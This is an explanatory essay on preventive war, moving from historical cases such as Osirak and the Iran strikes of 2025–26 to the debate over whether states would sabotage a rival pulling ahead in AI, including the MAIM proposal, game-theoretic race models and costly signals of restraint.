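A state that can't contain a rival, match its growth or find allies may still be able to attack it first. Records of such decisions, some kept secret for decades, show that leaders weighed how far power would shift, whether an attack would work and how the enemy would respond. The best-documented cases concern a rival's first nuclear weapons, which shift power faster than economic growth has so far.

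### When an early attack pays

*Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, argues that the decision to attack early should depend on how certain a government is that the enemy will attack, and how much better it would do by striking first. Suppose a war now would do a state 30 units of harm, and a war later, at a moment the enemy chose, would do 100. If the later war is the only danger in waiting, attacking now makes sense only when that war is more than 30 percent likely. If a war now would do 80 units of harm, the threshold rises to 80 percent. RAND finds that a near-certain threat and a large advantage from striking first seldom occur together, and its main example of both is Israel in 1967.

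This test leaves out what Fearon's declining state fears most, a bad peace under a stronger rival. If that peace would mean a loss of 25 and the chance of a later war is only 10 percent, the average loss from waiting is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 25 = 32.5, so fighting now, at a loss of 30, looks better.

A state that strikes first can also lose the support of its allies. In October 1973 Israel's leaders decided not to preempt an Egyptian attack that they expected within hours, because they feared losing American support. RAND adds that the strongest states are best able to strike first but usually have the least need to, because they can deter most enemies or defend themselves.

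| Case | Expected shift | Chance of success | Expected retaliation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–1954 | End of the American atomic monopoly | Low, with few bombs and no means of occupying the country | Soviet conquest of Western Europe | Held back |
| United States and China, 1963–1964 | A Chinese bomb | A delay of four or five years | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | Held back |
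| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Chinese missiles able to reach more Soviet cities | Good against factories, uncertain against finished weapons | A few nuclear weapons and a long border war | Threatened, then negotiated |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | A reactor about to start | Good, against a single building | Little, since Iraq was fighting Iran | Attacked |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Uranium close to weapons grade | Good against known plants, poor against hidden uranium | Missiles fired at Israel and American bases | Attacked |

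### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. In the thesis *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?*, Air Force major Prebeck (1993) describes the Americans who wanted preventive war in these years as a vocal minority that included civilian heads of the Defense Department. As early as August 1945, Major General Orvil Anderson proposed that the United States order any country that threatened the peace to stop, and bomb it if it refused.

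The atomic monopoly gave the United States less power than Anderson's plan required. The country had about 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. A decision also did not seem urgent in the summer of 1949, because American intelligence expected the monopoly to last a few more years. By the time the United States had enough bombs to do far more damage, the Soviet Union also had atomic bombs.

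Leaders also had moral objections. In 1950 President Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States". Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, lost his post that year after he advocated preventive war in public. In 1953 Eisenhower, worried about the cost of the arms race, wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His government rejected the idea in a policy paper adopted in December 1954. Because the moral and military objections were both reasons not to attack, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

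### China's first bomb

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate about China's nuclear program. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the Pentagon a list of ways to coerce China, from propaganda and blockades to sabotage, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But in his covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called the use of overt force unrealistic, because China might retaliate and would have no reason to keep a test ban treaty signed under duress.

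Kennedy hoped for Soviet help, which would have made retaliation less likely. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and predicted that having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would not shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

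Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then questioned whether the threat justified any of this. His 1963 study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia, because American forces could strike China but China could not strike the United States. A second study, in April 1964, estimated that an attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The main advantage of an attack would be removing India's most immediate reason for building its own bomb. George Rathjens, an official at the US arms control agency, objected that Johnson gave the effect on India too little weight, and that the United States would suffer far more than China would from losing two or three of its largest cities. India's nuclear test in 1974 suggests that Rathjens was right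 to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons.

An attack might also have hit the wrong plant. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, made in a reactor they thought was at a plant in Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou instead. Robert Johnson considered the Lanzhou plant unfinished, but it had produced suitable uranium by January 1964.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test its bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They kept the option of bombing the nuclear sites if a war broke out for other reasons, and approached the Soviet Union again about joint action. The Soviet ambassador turned down national security adviser McGeorge Bundy ten days later, and China tested its bomb on 16 October. Johnson was also campaigning for election as the candidate of peace, which probably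 made restraint more attractive.

Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good. The later record supports them, since China did not use its new weapons to attack its neighbours. A delay of four or five years would also have changed little in the long run, because China would still have had decades to build its arsenal.

### The Soviet threat of 1969

Five years after the Soviet Union refused to act against China, it considered an attack of its own, or at least wanted others to think so. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites.

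China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but it had few weapons and no missile that could reach Moscow. Soviet forces could have wrecked the known factories, but they could not have been sure of destroying every finished weapon. RAND treats the ability to destroy all of them as a minimum requirement for an attack in all but the most desperate circumstances. An attack could also have led to a long war against a country with a much larger population.

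The United States publicly expressed concern about a wider war, and in September China agreed to resume border talks. Historians still don't know whether Soviet leaders seriously intended an attack, and Burr and Richelson leave the question open. The threat helped bring China back to the talks, but it also helped push China towards the United States, whose president, Richard Nixon, was already looking for a new relationship with China.

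### Osirak

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in the 1970s, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Begin expected the reactor to start running within months, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so Israel faced a deadline. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor and all returned safely. Iraq, in the first year of its war with Iran, did not retaliate. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, and the United States briefly delayed deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel.

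The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq kept its nuclear ambitions. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid turned a hesitant programme into a secret and determined one, which was approaching a bomb by 1991. Defenders of the raid answer that without it Iraq might have had plutonium as well. Nobody can settle this, because the programme ended after the 1991 Gulf War. Prebeck points out that even weeks of American-led bombing in that war missed much of the programme.

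Some strikes have worked better. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. Syria depended heavily on North Korean help, whereas Iraq had its own scientists and the money to continue.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. Weapons need about 90 percent, which is a short technical step from 60. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the stockpile could yield as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Israel's government said time was running out, although American intelligence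 had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

An attack on Iran was unusually likely to succeed. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in 2024 and badly weakened its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, and the United States had bombs heavy enough to reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, which is inside a mountain. Iran fired several hundred missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American base in Qatar after giving warning.

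The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They also destroyed plants that prepared uranium for enrichment, according to the satellite images described in Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025). The White House claimed that the sites were "totally obliterated". American and Israeli intelligence reports estimated a delay of between one or two years and "several", according to The Algemeiner's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran's Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel* (2025).

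The uranium itself probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but the IAEA has been unable to verify the stockpile since the bombing. The agency had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attack began. In November 2026 it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) identifies another tunnel complex, under Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran could rebuild.

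On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They said the war was meant to stop an Iranian bomb, but after three months the IAEA's assessment of the nuclear programme had barely changed, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). That is weak evidence about the programme, because inspectors could not enter the bombed sites. In November Iran refused to discuss the return of inspectors while American threats continued. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that Iranian officials also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 percent.

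The strikes of June 2025 almost certainly delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but they also left the outside world knowing much less about it, and the attackers went back to war within nine months. RAND had warned in 2006 that force can set back a state's nuclear programme, but that permanently ending the threat generally requires replacing the government.

### Do democracies start preventive wars?

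Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, claims that no democracy has started a preventive war. In Schweller's account, voters bear the burden of war and dislike attacking a country that has not attacked them. Declining democracies therefore accommodate a rising democracy, and seek allies or arm themselves against a rising dictatorship. Stanley Baldwin, Britain's prime minister in the mid-1930s, told Parliament that calling for rearmament against Germany would have lost him the election. Voters who opposed rearmament were unlikely to support an attack.

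Schweller limits the argument to strong opponents and counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, so the Osirak raid is not an exception. Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt is a harder case. Egypt had agreed the year before to buy a large quantity of Soviet-bloc weapons, and Israel, alongside Britain and France, attacked before the Egyptian army had learned to use them. Jack Levy and Joseph Gochal argued in a 2001 article that this was a preventive war by a democracy. But Egypt was not a great power, and neither was Iraq in 2003 or Iran in 2025.

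Democracies have clearly started preventive wars against weaker states, but none has started one against a rival great power. Democracy may have little to do with this. Since 1945 nuclear weapons have given every government a strong reason not to attack a great power, and the Soviet dictatorship also held back in 1969. In the debate about China, the elected president favoured action more strongly than the generals did in their memo.

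### Specific targets and missing cases

Governments have attacked early when they could identify a specific target and its owner could not hurt them badly in return. The campaigns against Iran went well beyond nuclear sites, to military commanders and finally the head of state, but Iran was still much weaker than its attackers. Leaders chose to wait when the rival or its allies could inflict heavy losses, as in the American and Soviet cases.

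No state has attacked a nuclear-armed great power merely to stop its economic growth. Destroying a single building would not stop an economy, and economic growth rarely creates a deadline for attacking, as a reactor's planned start does. The fears that influenced Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 were partly economic, but each government also faced a deadline, set by Russia's rearmament plan in Germany's case and by shrinking oil stocks in Japan's. Neither faced nuclear weapons.

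These cases are a poor sample of the times governments feared a shift in power, because programmes that the fear of attack deterred leave little trace. RAND thought that preventive attacks would frighten some states out of seeking nuclear weapons and convince others that they needed them. It contrasted Libya, which gave up its programme after the invasion of Iraq, with Iran, which did not. Decisions not to attack are also easy to miss. In 1988 Bundy dismissed the White House discussions about China as mere talk, but later documents revealed the planning behind them. Historians know much less about what Soviet leaders discussed in 1969.

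The lack of attacks meant to stop another state's economic growth is even weaker evidence, because few great powers have ever grown fast enough to tempt a rival to attack.

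## Would rivals attack or sabotage a state that is pulling ahead in AI?

No government has yet attacked a nuclear-armed great power to slow its economic growth. But in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argued that a great power would sabotage any rival that tried to build superintelligence alone, and that fear of sabotage could keep every state from trying.

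In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to use covert sabotage and cyberattacks before physical attacks, so their forecast is closer to Burdette and Demelash's than it appears.

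### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. This creates a commitment problem, because the state could later break any promise to use that power with restraint. Its rivals would also suffer if it lost control of the AI. The rivals would therefore disable the project while they still could, and a government that foresaw this would have little reason to start one.

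In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War was stable because each side could retaliate, so neither had anything to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference and compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison gives their argument little support, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

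Delaney divides the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each. First, China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70 percent). Second, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60 percent). Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, and small changes to them shift the result a lot. With 80 percent at each step the result would be about 51 percent, and with 50 percent it would be about 13 percent.

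### Seeing the danger in time

A rival has to know when the leader's project becomes dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at *intelligence recursion*, meaning fully autonomous research in which a large fleet of AIs builds its own successors. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that a government could recognise the critical moment from outside. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side scrutinises the other so intensely that misperception becomes very likely. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks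 and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

A leader could also approach the red line gradually, adding computing power and automating research in steps too small for any one to seem worth a crisis. People at Google DeepMind were still involved in about 88 percent of code changes in October 2026, and it isn't obvious which lower figure should alarm a foreign government.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be. No state has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point, but everyone would recognise an attack on the grid as hostile, whereas a company that trains a better model thinks it is doing business, and its government may not realise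 that a rival sees the training as a threat.

### What sabotage could achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is easy to disrupt. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, most labs have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rehman and colleagues disagree about physical attacks, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

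The leader's growth would also repair some of the damage. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power, is on a steady course to reach 250 in a year, and loses 50 in an attack that leaves its chip suppliers untouched. The new chips on their way would add 50 units in a little over five months and 58 in six, if the country had somewhere to put them. An attack would therefore have to destroy about 58 of the 100 units to keep the United States below its earlier level for six months, Delaney's minimum. A six-month setback might still be very valuable to China, whose best models have trailed American ones by about seven months. A break in the chip supply would last longer, and doubts about whether an intruder had tampered with a model might too, since no army would want to rely on a suspect model.

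Sabotage may also get harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer mutual deterrence to a race, but they note that better AI surveillance could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that a project's security has to be strong enough to keep its technology from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor and interfere with it. A state can hardly set its defences that precisely.

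The sharpest practical disagreement is over whether states should harden their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM depends on vulnerability. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which would make an attack less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. The case for resilience is stronger in the long run, since a state that can't be crippled by surprise has less reason to panic. The transition is dangerous, though, because hardening takes years and rivals can see it happening. A rival that relied on sabotage might act before the work was finished.

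### Keeping retaliation limited

MAIM's proponents want rivals to escalate in steps, so that a small attack warns the leader before a large one follows. Delaney agrees that this could show where a rival's limits are, and that governments already treat cyberattacks as normal, but governments don't see strikes on an adversary's civilian data centres that way. AI infrastructure is also part of a country's wider economic and military strength, so an attack on it may look more serious than the attacker intended.

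Covert sabotage would be less likely to provoke retaliation, because the victim might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM still works in this case, since the risk of losing a project deters a government no matter who causes the loss. But an untraceable attack is a poor way to communicate a demand, and the victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues call a threat to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply the same words to the pursuit of total dominance. They expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. If each government sincerely believes that the other started the conflict, both are likely to retaliate more harshly than an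 outsider would think proportionate.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they say a government that could see an intelligence explosion under way in the other country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

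An attack on data centres is easier to imagine during a war already under way. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, it responded in March 2026 by bombing Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

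### Why the leader might race anyway

Rehman and colleagues point out that a leader that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, just as it would in an attack. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader and its rival would manage to stop the project 80 percent of the time. Racing on is then worth 20 on average, compared with nothing for giving up. The threat deters the leader only if a successful attack also does more than 25 in damage beyond the loss of the project. Rivals would then have to threaten something worse than sabotage, which makes it harder to believe that the conflict would stay small. The leader might also hope to finish before they acted, because superintelligence could protect it from attack.

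The leader may think its rival is bluffing. Delaney recalls that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. But most Americans care little about dominating the world through AI and would care much more about avoiding nuclear war. China might also offer to limit its own AI in return, which would make it easier for the leader to back down.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to divert money from research to protecting its project, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking its rivals. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These benefits are plausible but much smaller than those of a reliable deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would endanger peace in any race to superintelligence,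 with or without MAIM. They are right, and this is a reason to take the danger of sabotage seriously even if MAIM would not produce a stable peace.

Russia may have a stronger motive than China to attack or sabotage the leader, because it has little chance of catching up in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country in that position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

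### What a rival would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash explain preventive attacks by four variables: the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of attack would work, what those attacks would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. Clark (2025) quotes these variables in *Import AI 430* from the later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

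The pressure to attack or sabotage is greatest when national leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and permanently. Powell's condition for preventive war gives a rough idea of how much a rival would risk. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war today, a limited war destroys 5 percent of what is at stake, and a nuclear war destroys 90 percent. The rival thinks superintelligence might soon make the leading state certain to win.

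| Rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will soon be certain to win | Highest risk of nuclear war at which attacking still looks better than waiting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | none |

In the last row, the rival wouldn't attack even if nuclear war were impossible, because the limited war alone would do it more harm than it expects to suffer by waiting. A fully convinced government would accept a one-in-three risk of nuclear war. Real leaders would probably be more cautious, and the model also assumes that the rival must attack now or not at all. If it could wait for better evidence and still act in time, it should wait.

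The shift must also last to give a rival reason to fight. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the next two years account for only about 9 percent of all future value, so a rival that expected to catch up within two years would have little to fight for, unless the leader could use that time to disarm it. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about how large the shift would be. Fearon, a contributor, argues that AGI would allow neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence against nuclear weapons, because nobody could test either under real conditions and the defender could respond with decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If so, even a much richer state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

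If Fearon is right, the leader's chance of winning never gets close to certainty, and the top row of the table describes a mistake. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, warns that the mistake could still start a war, because governments act on what they believe AGI can do. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how capable anyone's AI is, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, because a fast race in secret would leave governments with the same uncertainty and less time to think.

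How well an attack would work depends on the disputed questions about sabotage, and how much harm the attacker would suffer depends mostly on nuclear weapons. The last factor is whether conflict seems inevitable, which depends partly on whether a state fears that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that it thought threatened its core interests, so Chinese leaders would be slow to trust American promises. But the United States might leave China alone even if it could win any war, because a confrontation would divert resources from its own growth and perhaps put American cities at risk.

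Few governments seem to hold the beliefs that would make an attack attractive. As Mazarr reads them, most accounts of official Chinese thinking show no fear that a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. He also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps. Rendall and colleagues think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of war but also leads them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Clark infers from Burdette and Demelash that convincing leaders of AI's power could make them more willing to attack. According to the RAND summary in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make pressure for preventive action especially powerful, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

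The low probability of war that Burdette and Demelash report therefore depends partly on what leaders believe, and those beliefs could change quickly. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor safeguard, because a government that learned about superintelligence only when a rival was close to it would have no time to respond carefully.

### Why the leader might attack first

A state with a monopoly on AGI is already ahead, but it could lose that advantage if a rival also gets AGI. Suppose AGI raises the leader's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.95, and a rival's AGI would bring it back down to 0.5. The laggard faces a loss of 0.45 before the leader gets AGI, and the leader then faces the same loss before the laggard gets it. Since the two losses are equal, other variables must explain why the leader would be the likelier attacker.

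A lagging state would have to start a war because of a forecast about a technology that nobody has built. A state with a monopoly on AGI knows what AGI can do from using it. AGI may also help that state find targets and defend itself, so attacking a rival would look more effective and less damaging to itself. But if its economy were growing explosively, it could stay ahead much more safely by outgrowing its rival.

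The closest precedent is the American atomic monopoly, during which the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. An AGI monopolist might have a greater advantage than the United States had then, and a better idea of how soon it would end, but its rival would probably already have nuclear weapons, unlike the Soviet Union at the time. This comparison makes Burdette and Demelash's ranking plausible, but it doesn't make an attack likely.

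### What the game models show

States decide whether to race before they decide whether to attack. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game between two identical countries. Each either proceeds cautiously or rushes and neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either rushes, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe. When only one rushes, the cautious country still finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. A country that rushes while the other is cautious therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

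If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain from rushing alone is 16. The table gives one country's average payoff for two values of *c*.

| Cost of the risk (*c*) | Country's choice | Other country is cautious | Other country rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cautious | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | Rush | 66 | 50 |
| 25 | Cautious | 60 | 19 |
| 25 | Rush | 51 | 35 |

When the loss from the risk is 10, rushing gives a country a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both rush and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being cautious. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. When the loss is 25, each country does best by doing what the other does. This is a *coordination game*, in which both can stay cautious, but only if each trusts the other to do so.

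The countries in the model can't attack each other, but a penalty for rushing can represent the threat of sabotage. With the risk at 10, a penalty of more than 6 on a lone racer would make mutual caution stable, which is roughly what MAIM's proponents hope for. If both countries were already rushing, stopping the race would take a penalty of more than 16. At least with these numbers, sabotage is therefore better at preventing a race than at ending one.

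Abraham and colleagues also model a game that repeats until someone builds AGI, with each country earning ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If both countries commit to a fixed pace and the loss from the risk is 10, caution has to earn at least 0.67 more per round than rushing when AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, and at least 6 more when that chance is 50 percent. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is also when a rival would be most tempted to use sabotage. Restraint is easier if each country threatens to abandon caution for good once the other does, but each has to be able to tell when the other has cheated.

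The model assumes that the two countries are identical and have the same information, but the United States has far more computing power than China, and neither can see into the other's laboratories. It also assumes that being first is more valuable than being second, although Abraham and colleagues admit that a follower may benefit from the leader's work. China's experience with copying suggests that this benefit could matter a lot.

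Shared risk also makes cooperation possible in other game models. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, finds that accumulating dangers such as misuse or loss of control could give both countries reason to cooperate. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman concluded from their own game theory that an AI race would threaten international stability more than the nuclear race did. These results depend on the payoffs researchers choose, so they show what would make a race dangerous but don't measure how dangerous the real one is.

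Exercises with human players offer some evidence about how people reason under pressure. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants discussed how the American government should respond if China might reach AGI before an American company. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, as Burdette and Demelash would predict. Many of the proposals were meant to speed up American AI development, such as more investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data. But the participants were considering American policy with nothing at stake, so their answers are weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing or Moscow would do if the United States were pulling ahead.

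## Reassurance, restraint and negotiated settlements

Rivals that turn to containment, coalitions or sabotage assume that a leader's promises are worthless because of the commitment problem. They would have less reason to resist if something could hold the leader to its promises. When Britain made way for the United States around 1900, it had almost no such guarantee, yet the two countries stayed at peace.

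### How Britain made way for the United States

American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s, but the United States built a modern navy only later. In July 1895 Richard Olney, the American secretary of state, intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana and told Britain that his country was "practically sovereign on this continent". Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, rejected the claim. That December President Grover Cleveland told Congress that the United States would draw the border itself and resist any British attempt to cross it. In January 1896 the British cabinet decided to negotiate, although Salisbury would rather have held firm.

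| Years | What Britain conceded | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1896–1899 | Arbitration of the Venezuelan border, which it had refused | About 90 percent of the disputed land |
| 1901 | Its right, under an 1850 treaty, to an equal say over any canal across Central America | Equal tolls for British ships |
| 1903 | Most of Canada's claim on the Alaskan border | Two small islands |

Britain got little in return that could bind the United States. In May 1897 a treaty to send future disputes to arbitration fell three votes short in the US Senate. In 1912 Congress exempted American coastal shipping from tolls on the Panama Canal, which Britain considered a breach of the 1901 agreement. President Woodrow Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption two years later, though Britain could not have forced the repeal.

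Scholars explain Britain's choice in three main ways. Kori Schake's *Safe Passage* (2017) emphasises that Britain and the United States had come to see themselves as similar to each other and different from everyone else. This explains why relations were better than in 1812, when the two fought, because Britain had since given many more men the vote, in 1867 and 1884. But Britain also settled its quarrels with two countries that were not democracies, Japan in 1902 and Russia in 1907.

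Others attribute the peace between Britain and the United States to distance. The United States wanted control of its own hemisphere, and Britain's survival depended on the waters around Britain and the route to India. Distance alone can't explain the peace, because the two countries went to war in 1812 despite it.

The German threat explains Britain's later concessions better than its first. Germany passed the law that began its battle fleet in March 1898, two years after Britain had backed down over Venezuela. In 1896 Britain worried more about France and Russia, although the German emperor added to Britain's sense of isolation when he sent a telegram congratulating the Boers of southern Africa on defeating a British-backed raid. By 1901 Britain was fighting the Boers and watching Germany build ships across the North Sea.

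The most convincing explanation for Britain's accommodation of the United States is that American demands were limited and far away, while Britain needed its ships against enemies closer to home. Shared values probably also made it easier for Britain to believe that the demands would stop. If the United States pulled away in AI, China would be in Britain's position, but it has no nearer rival that it fears more, as Britain had in Germany. Distance might also protect China less against an AI leader.

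### Costs that make a promise believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. They call this *restraint* and argue that it would serve American interests, because even a war the United States was likely to win would be extremely costly.

A state can make a promise whatever its intentions, so they look at *costly signals*, actions that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by taking. They borrow four kinds from Quek. The first three examples in the table come from efforts to show that a state will fight or keep its word, and the last is their own idea for showing restraint.

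| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping its word save it the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public promise that would ruin its reputation if broken |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a base to defend an ally |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Running that base for decades |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the payment | Assets that a third country holds |

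In one model, a leader may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating the rival, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained leader will accept a sunk cost of at most 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one will accept up to 120, since it avoids the war and then gets to dominate. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so accepting it can't show the rival that a leader is restrained. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

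If the penalty for breaking the promise is more than 100, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping its word, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces. In theory, tying hands and reducible costs can both create such a penalty.

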